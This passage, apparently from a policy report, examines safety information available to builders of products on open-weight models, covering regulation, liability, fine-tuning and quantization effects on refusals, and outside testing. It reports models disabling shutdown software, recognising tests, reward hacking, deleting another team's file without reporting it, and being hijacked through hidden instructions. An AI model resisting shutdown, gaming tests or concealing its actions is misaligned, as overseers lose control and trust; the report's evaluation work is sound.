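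On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies and concerned security and copyright (Global Relay, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). Both are legitimate priorities, but requests about them don't check whether builders are getting the documents they are due under Article 53.

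National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk duties, and many are behind schedule. Member states were due to tell the Commission about their central contact point for this work by August 2025, but 高雅 reports that only eight had done so by March 2026.

### California's transparency reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Unlike the EU, California made no exception for open-weight models.

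When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a transparency report that lists the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. It must also give people a way to contact it, which could help a builder that would otherwise have no one to ask. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. A model card can serve as the report if it contains all of this information.

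Catastrophic risk here means the risk of materially contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a danger such as weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. A tool that omits one medicine from one summary in two hundred could harm many patients over a year and still fall well outside this definition.

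Developers may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the large developers, but the law doesn't give builders a right to sue for missing information.

### Who pays when the product fails

Suppose a patient has a serious bleed because the hospital tool left out a blood thinner. The hospital company may want the model's releaser to share the cost, but the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences are written to prevent that. Both offer the model "as is", with no warranty that it suits any particular purpose, and exclude the releaser's liability for damages. Apache 2.0 also makes users responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate. Its liability exclusion does not apply where the law requires otherwise, for example in some cases of gross negligence.

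These disclaimers don't bind the patient, who never accepted the licence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The patient must show that the tool was defective and caused the injury, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The hospital company can't exclude this liability by contract.

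The patient might also have a claim against the releaser, since the directive covers makers of defective components. But it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university group released the model as a research project, the hospital company would be liable for the faulty component and the group would not.

The law is less clear for a company such as Alibaba. Uploading open-source software to a public repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market, but it can if the upload is part of a commercial activity. Charging for the software is clearly commercial. Courts have not yet decided whether a free download is commercial when it attracts customers to a paid hosted version, or whether weights without training data count as open-source software.

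Even if the directive covers the releaser, the releaser can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the design of the hospital company's product. The company fine-tuned the model, perhaps used a volunteer's quantized copy, and wrote the software that selects which parts of the record go into the model. Unless someone tested the model before and after each change, it will be hard to tell which step caused the omission. The company could pay the patient and then try to recover part of the money from the releaser under national law, but the releaser could invoke the licence's disclaimer.

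Missing safety information can also make it harder for the company to defend itself against the patient's claim. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and can presume that the tool was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when the patient has shown that one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The company may try to rebut either presumption, but if the releaser never shared its test results, the company will have to rely on its own.

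## Do the releaser's safety results hold in the builder's own product?

A safety test measures a model with particular weights, stored at a particular precision, and with particular instructions, guardrails, tools and users. Most of these have usually changed by the time a builder's product goes on sale. The table shows typical changes for the hospital tool if the company starts from a model with 27 billion weights.

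| Part of the configuration | In the releaser's tests | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model as released | The model after more training on a few thousand record summaries |
| Precision | Usually sixteen bits per weight | Four bits, to fit on one graphics card |
| Instructions | Often none, or a short general prompt | A page of rules for writing discharge summaries |
| Guardrails | Sometimes the releaser's own | The company's own, or none |
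| Tools | Often none | A connection to the record system |
| Users | Testers and lists of set questions | Busy doctors |

If the instructions limit each draft to one page, the model has to leave something out, possibly a medicine. If the model can write to the record system, an error could delete a medicine from a patient's list, whereas a wrong answer in a test harms nobody. Testers mostly type clear questions, but a doctor may give the tool a badly scanned letter. The company can't learn from published studies how much its own instructions, tools and users affect safety. Guardrails, fine-tuning and quantization vary less from product to product, and researchers have measured their effects on a range of models.

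### The same model with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives results for one open-weight model in both forms. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and paid a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the findings. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. These terms rule out the most direct ways of influencing a report, although any paid assessor may hope for more work from the same client.

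The 84-page report covers 36 tests, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen tests measure what the model can do, 13 measure how it tends to behave, and seven measure how well it withstands attempts to bypass its safeguards. Concordia compared the model with its predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

| Risk area | What Concordia found |
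|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model can help users find and exploit weaknesses, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | It beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may make some laboratory work easier for non-experts |
| Chemistry | It knows a lot, but is not the strongest of the models tested |
| Harmful manipulation | Its attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoids persuasion on harmful topics more often than before, but clearly less often than the other models |
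| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long |

The model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. Its behaviour depended heavily on the guardrails. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. When testers tried to bypass its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised its robustness to such attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

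Concordia also reports that, with guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. A company that downloads V4 Pro without those guardrails can't rely on that finding. It could build its own guardrails, but the safety gain would depend on how good they were.

The shutdown figures need particular care because Concordia often saw signs of evaluation awareness, especially on two well-known benchmarks, one of which tests resistance to shutdown. A model that detects a test may behave differently when a shutdown is real, and nobody knows whether it would resist more or less. The model also showed some tendency to search for answers or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem, though Concordia found few cases where this gave it an exact shortcut.

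Concordia did black-box testing, sending prompts through an API and studying the outputs without examining the weights. Its results therefore describe the model behind that API, and a builder's fine-tuned four-bit copy could behave quite differently.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) credits Xiangyu Qi and colleagues with first showing this in 2023. After Qi's team fine-tuned a leading model on ordinary instructions and answers, the model complied with harmful requests more often. Other researchers have since found the same effect in several families of open-weight models.

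One explanation is that safety training is shallow. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites 2025 research suggesting that it mainly affects the first few words of a reply and a small share of the weights, so training for another purpose can easily undo it. But Kaustubh Ponkshe and colleagues found in 2025 that the weight changes behind safety can't be cleanly separated from those behind ability. If they are right, a builder can't simply protect the parts of a model responsible for safety and train the rest.

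Seth and colleagues measured the effect on four small models. They trained each model for one pass over a harmless dataset using LoRA, a common method that needs little compute and adds a small set of new weights. They then averaged each model's refusal rates over seven benchmarks. The table gives the average refusal rate before training and the change in percentage points after it.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
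|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before | 80.3% | 78.1% | 70.1% | 65.5% |
| After maths | −2.8 | −5.6 | 0.0 | −4.6 |
| After computer code | −29.2 | −64.5 | −22.9 | −0.3 |
| After general instructions | −39.9 | −44.2 | −26.4 | −31.1 |
| After medicine | −23.8 | −15.7 | – | – |
| After law | −28.4 | −35.9 | – | – |

Refusal rates fell in 15 of the 16 cases, but by very different amounts. Training on code left Qwen3's rate almost unchanged but cut the smaller Llama's from 78.1% to 13.6%. The hospital company therefore can't use results from someone else's model, or even from the same model trained on another dataset, to estimate how much its own model's refusal rate will fall. A single benchmark could also mislead the company. After medical training, the larger Llama refused 79.5% of the requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another.

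#### Two products and their repair

Seth and colleagues also built two products like those a hospital or bank might want. For the first, they trained Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A company that tested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

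They then repaired the model by blending some of its layers with those of a copy trained for safety. This took 4.3 seconds, raised refusals to 72.0% and left the exam score at 53.1%. But another repair method, applied at full strength, cut refusals to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%.

The second product was an assistant for credit decisions, trained on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to draw out unlawful discrimination, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of replies that gave reasons such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. After repairs, general refusals reached 97.5%, but biased reasons still appeared in 83.3% of replies. The discrimination percentages would fit a set of just 24 prompts, so the exact sizes of those changes are uncertain. The original model's 66.7% was already alarming,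 and a bank would not have found it with a general safety benchmark.

In the wider comparison, some repairs raised the refusal rate well above its original level. For the larger Llama trained on law, one method that reruns the fine-tuning with added protection raised the rate from 51.9% to 93.6%. This may not be an improvement, because the average doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests or too many. Seth and colleagues ran each setting only once, and they work for Lexsi Labs, which sells commercial licences for the repair software.

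#### Effects closer to the hospital's task

Lost refusals matter less in the hospital tool than in a public chatbot, since doctors use the tool to draft summaries and have little reason to ask it for anything dangerous. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tests skills more relevant to the hospital tool. It reports that a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on medical text did worse than the original on all six safety measures, which included handling contradictions, reasoning about the order of events and treating demographic groups fairly.

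Patient records often contain contradictory entries. Doctors may stop a blood thinner before an operation and restart it two days later, and the summary has to give the final state. If medical training makes a model worse at identifying that state, the training the company does to improve its product could harm it. However, the comparison involves only one pair of models, and the company would train on summaries written by doctors, which might well teach the skill.

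Medical training can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with the general models they were built from and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their general versions, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. For MedGemma, the result depended on the model's size.

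### Quantization

Rounding a model's weights is a less deliberate change than fine-tuning, and the evidence on its effects is more mixed. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five models with seven to eight billion weights each, at sixteen, eight and four bits per weight. Three had extra medical training.

When quantized to eight bits, the models did about as well as the originals on multiple-choice questions. Twagirayezu and Mitra slightly overstate this result when they call eight-bit precision "universally safe". On open-ended health conversations, Qwen2.5 7B's score for emergencies fell from 28.9% to 26.2%, although the test contained only 19 emergencies.

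The four-bit results varied much more. Llama 3.1 8B's score barely changed on one set of medical exam questions (53.3% before, 53.1% after) but fell from 49.4% to 38.0% on the health conversations. Qwen2.5's overall score on the conversations hardly changed, but its score for emergencies dropped to 21.2%. The models graded their own replies in this test, so a four-bit model's mistakes could affect both the replies and the grades. One medical model appeared to improve, which Twagirayezu and Mitra attribute to self-grading.

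They also report that the score of BioMistral 7B, a medical model, fell from 21.3% to 17.1% on another exam when the model was quantized to four bits, a relative drop of 19.7%. They conclude that medical training doesn't protect a model from quantization. Guessing would score about 25% on questions with four options, so the model may have been struggling with the answer format as much as with the medicine.

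Twagirayezu and Mitra also sent the models 450 harmful medical requests. Before quantization, refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a far larger difference than quantization made to any one model. Qwen2.5 refused 17.8% fewer requests at four bits than before quantization, even though its exam scores held up well, so accuracy tests alone would not have revealed the change. Two attempts to restore lost accuracy raised scores on one exam and lowered them on the other.

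Quantization may degrade larger models less. Twagirayezu and Mitra cite a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which quantization preserved performance on biomedical text tasks, mostly in models with 65 to 72 billion weights. The hospital's model has 27 billion weights, which is between the sizes in the two studies.

#### Averages that hide changes

Studies disagree on whether quantization improves or worsens a model's general safety. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) notes that earlier audits found refusals rising or falling depending on the model and quantization method. One of those audits, by Kharinaev and colleagues (2025), covered 66 quantized versions of four models and found that no method was consistently best.

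Opposite changes in individual models can cancel out in the average across models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured what share of 250 safe requests very small models wrongly refused. After four-bit quantization, the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a slightly larger model from the same family. The average barely changed, from 18.6% to 19.1%.

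The same thing can happen within a single model. A language model keeps a working memory of the text it has processed, called the KV cache, and a long patient record takes up a lot of it. A builder can quantize this memory as well as the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested the effect with 320 harmful prompts. At eight bits, refusal rates for six models stayed within two percentage points of their original levels. At two bits, Gemma 2 9B's rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4%.

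At four bits, DeepSeek 7B's refusal rate fell only slightly, from 51.9% to 49.7%, but the model refused a different set of prompts. It complied with about 22 prompts it had previously refused, or 13.3% of them, and refused about 15 it had previously complied with. In the hospital tool, the equivalent would be an unchanged omission rate with different medicines missing. If the company had added a check for the medicines that the original model tended to leave out, the check might miss the new omissions.

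### What gets lost between a model and its copies

To judge which of these results apply, a builder has to know how its copy of the model has already been modified. That information tends to get scarcer each time a model is modified to make a new one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models had cards labeled as automatically generated. A short card can be adequate if it links to the parent's, but the test results on the parent's card are from tests of the parent, not the derived model.

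Derived models also lose licence terms. In the same study, about 15% of them had a different licence from their parent, and most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include its terms and restrictions. But Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often had Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions.

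Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 still require people who redistribute a model to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 4,077 models labelled as permissively licensed on Hugging Face, 95.8% lacked the full licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications that used a model with both, only 5.75% kept the notice.

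If the hospital company installs the model on hospitals' own machines, it is redistributing the model and has to meet these conditions. A copy with only "Apache 2.0" in its header doesn't give the company the notices it must pass on. Jewitt and colleagues warn that reuse without these notices may fall outside the licence, which would leave the company without permission to use the work.

Lost restrictions on use are a more direct safety problem. Some AI licences forbid uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that applications kept this type of licence in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of the 321 applications that used the code model StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 did not carry StarCoder's licence label.

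These figures probably overstate how many developers ignore the restrictions, because an application's label may describe only its own code. Both studies also cover only the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face that declare their training data. Still, the hospital company could choose a model labelled Apache 2.0 and never learn that the original releaser had banned medical use, perhaps because tests showed that the model was bad at it.

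### Hidden parents

Sometimes the builder can't look up the parent model. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no parent listed. Some of these were trained from scratch and have no parent, but a builder can't tell which ones from the missing entry alone.

Chae and colleagues call this the "hidden heritage problem". They also apply the term to models that shaped another model through their outputs, for example by writing its training data. A builder that doesn't know about these models can't tell where its own model's refusal behaviour came from, or which known faults to look for. Not knowing a model's ancestry also makes it harder to secure. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites 2025 research showing that attacks developed against a parent work better on its descendants than attacks developed against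 unrelated models. One method for detecting backdoors (harmful behaviours deliberately planted in a model) also works less well without the parent's weights.

Large companies leave out parent models too. In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor launched Composer 2 as its own model without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Users spotted references to Kimi, and a Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor later described the training in a paper, but Cursor has not disclosed the data it added for the next version.

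Rakuten (2026), the Japanese internet company, says in the model card for RakutenAI-3.0 that it drew on "the best from the open-source community", without naming a model. The card lists 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token, the same figures as DeepSeek's V3. This suggests that Rakuten built on V3's weights but doesn't prove it, since anyone can train a new model to a published design. In the card's section on limitations, Rakuten warns only of "biased, inaccurate, or unsafe outputs".

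#### Tracing a model's origins

A builder can sometimes identify a model's parent even when the header of the model's card doesn't name it. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) removed the headers from 2,055 derived models' cards and found the right parent mentioned in the remaining text in 54.3% of cases. If the text doesn't help, the builder may be able to identify the parent from the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's software, which compares samples of two models' weights, identified the right parent in all 13 cases in a small test.

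Weights reveal much less about models that contributed only data. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used an AI agent to trace such links through papers, model cards and code for four unusually well-documented releases, and found chains up to eight steps long. For example, SmolLM3 was trained on mathematical web pages selected by a classifier, which had itself been trained on ratings by Meta's Llama 3. SmolLM3's model card does not mention Llama, whose licence forbids using its outputs to improve other language models. It is an open question whether that restriction covers such a distant link.

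Training data is sometimes derived from the benchmarks used to test a model. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 model partly on prompts derived from IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, and also reported the model's IFEval score. Adhikesaven and colleagues don't describe this as a leak of the test answers, but a model that has practised on similar prompts may score higher than its general ability to follow instructions would justify. If the hospital company chose a model for its IFEval score, the model might follow the rules for discharge summaries less reliably than the company had hoped.

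The company can at least avoid adding hidden steps of its own. It could download the original weights from the releaser, quantize them itself instead of using a volunteer's copy, and record the settings and data for every change. It would then know everything done to the model since its release. For earlier steps it would depend on the releaser, who may not know about them either. Some models' own developers had not known about links that Adhikesaven and colleagues found.

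## What do outside testers and community red-teaming add?

A builder that can't get safety information from a model's releaser may find it in tests by outsiders. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the releaser's permission, and government institutes, research groups, contest organisers and online platforms all publish results.

| Source | Who chooses the tests | Who pays | How soon results appear | What a builder can use |
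|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Officials, mostly with national security in mind | Taxpayers | Often one to five weeks after release | Detailed reports on a few leading models |
| Independent research groups | The group, or a client that hires it | Donors, clients or the group's own business | Days to months | Particular faults to look for |
| Public red-teaming events | The organiser sets the targets, and participants choose their methods | The organiser, releasers or other sponsors | During the event or months later | Rough comparisons, and sometimes descriptions of faults |
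| Hosting and comparison platforms | The platform, often from public benchmarks | The platform | When the platform adds the model | A quick way to shorten a list of candidates |

### Government institutes

The main US government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which has recently begun to call it CAISSI. Its reports on DeepSeek and Kimi models mostly cover what the models can do.

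| Model | Report published | Abilities tested | Safety tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Cyberattacks, software, science, maths | Political censorship only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | The same, plus abstract reasoning | Nothing |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Cyberattacks, software, science, maths | Refusals and resistance to hijacking |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Cyberattacks | Whether safeguards stopped cyberattack tasks |

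Even a report on a model's capabilities can help a builder judge how far to trust its releaser. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) estimated the gap at about eight months. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks in advance. Two were not public, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained on their answers.

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when testers asked in Chinese, but only 7% when they asked in English. A company building a news product on the model would have missed most of this agreement if it had tested only in English.

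*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's launch and four days before the date by which its developer, Moonshot, had promised to release the weights, so builders could read it before they downloaded anything. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The report covers only cyberattacks, so the hospital company would learn almost nothing from it about discharge summaries.

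CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is much more useful to builders. It covers cyberattacks, safeguards and the security of agents, on which Z.ai, the Beijing company that released GLM-5.2, had reported no results. CAISI's staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own servers without extra guardrails, as a builder might. They used an eight-bit copy because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers, and they repeated two of Z.ai's benchmarks to check that the copy worked.

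GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but none of ten longer tasks that involved developing attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones.

The hijacking tests matter more to the hospital company. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email, to make the model misuse its access to other systems. The hospital tool reads letters from outside the hospital, so an attacker could hide instructions in one. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 is probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, but easier to hijack than the closed American models it tested.

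A month passed between GLM-5.2's release and this report. NIST has since listed an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

The open-weight models in NIST's list of evaluations are all Chinese, and all were among the most capable of their time. That makes sense for a government tracking a rival's progress. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also covers strong models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. But the hospital company needs a model that fits on one graphics card, and these models are far too large. None of the four reports in the table is about a Qwen model, even though Qwen is the most-downloaded family of language models.

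### Independent research groups

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about ten days after the model's release on 17 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent, including whether it exceeds its instructions, evades human oversight or improperly influences people.

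When the model was warned that a shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly said to allow the shutdown. Builders write their own instructions, so the hospital company could add a similar line to its prompt and check whether it works on its own copy of the model. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with it. That result would matter to a hospital that runs several AI tools on one server.

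DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, computing power or special access. The 39% is still close to the 40% that Concordia AI, which DeepSeek paid, found for V4 Pro without guardrails. These were different models and probably different tests, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that the paid assessor was more lenient. Fangcun tested DeepSeek's hosted version, not a downloaded copy, and warned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested.

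Testers can get very different results from the same model by asking it different questions. The nonprofit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack and biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that the same model refused most malicious cyber requests. The two results are compatible, because CAISI's 30 requests stated a harmful purpose. When CAISI, like SaferAI, set technical tasks that didn't state one, GLM-5.2 refused none of them. A builder who read only one of these reports could conclude that the model refuses nearly everything or nothing.

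#### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on leading open and closed models. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. The company's researchers write the tests, run them on new releases and publish every result. They keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

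The next day, Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models had fared worst. This is too simple, at least for the benchmark that got the most press coverage. That benchmark measures reward hacking, which is when an agent finds a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the job. For example, if the hospital company automatically checks that each draft contains every medicine in the record, a model could pass by copying the whole list, including drugs that the doctors had stopped.

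Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and the seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Open-weight models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 (50.9% of runs) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), cheated more often. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. A builder therefore needs the result for the exact model, because neither the developer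 nor the openness of the weights reliably predicts how often a model cheats.

#### Who pays the testers

Testers who don't charge releasers can still have ties to them. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the first four places in the reward-hacking test. That is not evidence of bias, but outsiders can't check how hidden questions were scored.

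Transluce, a nonprofit tester, discloses its funding in unusually precise figures. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were donations without conditions. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and says it has done no paid evaluations.

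The policy follows a standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this standard has serious loopholes. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also can't stop testers from softening a report in the hope of getting access to the next model.

Outside testers' access is less of a concern with open-weight models. A releaser can refuse a critical tester an early copy, but it can't stop the tester from downloading the weights once they are public.

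### Public red-teaming events

Gray Swan also runs contests in which members of the public try to make models break their rules. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for the new series. One round ran from 16 to 27 November 2026:

| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Participants | 4,508 |
| Participants who broke at least one model | 1,179 |
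| Messages sent to the models | 5.7 million |
| Successful breaks | 157,308 (2.8% of messages) |
| Models tested | 26 |
| Lowest break rate | 0.3% (OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra) |
| Highest break rate | 11.4% (NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

Almost three-quarters of the 4,508 testers made no successful attack, which suggests that a small team of ordinary staff might have found nothing either. Few releasers could hire that many testers. The testers didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't choose a target based on a company's reputation.

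Gray Swan publishes break rates, which builders can use to compare models, and uses attacks from its contests in its private benchmarks. But a break rate of 11.4% doesn't describe any particular fault, so a releaser couldn't turn it into a helpful model card entry. The rate also depends on who took part. Contestants try hard to make a model misbehave because they want a prize, whereas a doctor using the hospital tool wants it to work.

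OpenAI planned to publish more detail from its own contest. In August 2025 it invited the public to look for new problems in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models, on the data-science site Kaggle. It offered $500,000 in prizes and let each team submit up to five problems. The suggested topics included deception, sabotage and evaluation awareness. OpenAI promised a report and a set of test questions drawn from the findings its judges confirmed. Such questions would be more useful to builders than a ranking, because builders could run them on their own fine-tuned copies. The contest opened on the day OpenAI released the models and their model card, so the original card could not include the participants' findings.

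*To Err Is AI* (Sean McGregor and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller event that did connect findings to documentation. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants earned money by showing that OLMo's documentation needed to disclose something about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards, and a panel from OLMo's safety programme decided what to change.

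Under these rules, an ordinary failure could win a prize if it was missing from the documentation. Someone who showed that the model often drops items from long lists would have had a reasonable claim to one, although the same finding would earn nothing in a contest about forbidden behaviour. The organisers also needed a releaser willing to judge the reports and edit its documents. Organisers can't count on that, especially if the model's team has already moved on to the next release.

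### Safety scores on hosting and comparison platforms

A "safe" label on a hosting platform may refer only to the file. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code and shows the result beside each file. A clean scan suggests that the file won't run malicious code on the computer that opens it, but it is no evidence about how the model will answer a doctor's questions.

Some platforms do rate how models behave. In 2025, Microsoft added a safety ranking to its Foundry model catalogue, based on public benchmarks for harmful requests, toxic text and hazardous knowledge. Because the benchmarks are public, builders can rerun them on a modified copy of a model, but model developers can also train on them.

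Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, launched a safety index on 1 December 2026 to help users choose between them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines four public evaluations with one of its own, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attacks. The index gives higher scores to models that refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, but a single score can hide the fact that a model refuses too much.

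Two days later Arena, a platform best known for ranking models by users' votes, published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models working as agents. Its staff picked 735 dangerous requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Arena ran each model on each request five times in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and other AI models graded the results.

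On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied least, at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied most, at 44.2%.

The repeated runs reveal more than the ranking does. M3.1 Flash complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If each run had carried the same independent 44.2% chance, this figure would have been about 95%:

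1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵ ≈ 0.95

M3.1 Flash tended to refuse some requests every time and comply with others repeatedly. A builder that sees this pattern in its own tests can look for what the model's failures have in common. The builder should also run each test more than once, because a single run would have missed about a third of the requests that M3.1 Flash sometimes complied with.

Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before eventually refusing. If the hospital tool can write to the record system, the company has to check what the tool did there as well as its reply.

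The ranking is a preview and does not yet include closed models. It can help a builder choose among the 15 ranked models, but doesn't show whether a closed model would have done better.

Cloud companies that rent out open-weight models gain if customers feel safe using them, which gives these companies a reason to publish safety tests. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares those three models with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8. The cloud company Ubicloud commissioned the study from the security firm Superagent because Ubicloud believed that dedicated independent studies of open-weight models "barely exist". Given Ubicloud's interest in the results, builders should give more weight to the study's methods and raw results than to its conclusions.

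### Do many inspectors make open weights safer?

Supporters of open weights often borrow an argument from open-source software. The programmer Eric Raymond summed it up in the 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". People read the code, someone finds a fault and proposes a fix, and users install the corrected version.

Nobody can find a fault in a model by reading its weights, so testers mostly run the model and study what it does, which they can also do with a closed model. Fangcun, for example, used DeepSeek's public API, and SaferAI tested closed models alongside GLM-5.2. But open weights also let testers remove the releaser's guardrails, study the model's internal workings, and repeat a test on exactly the same file years later. This access made possible CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, which gave builders safety results that Z.ai had not published.

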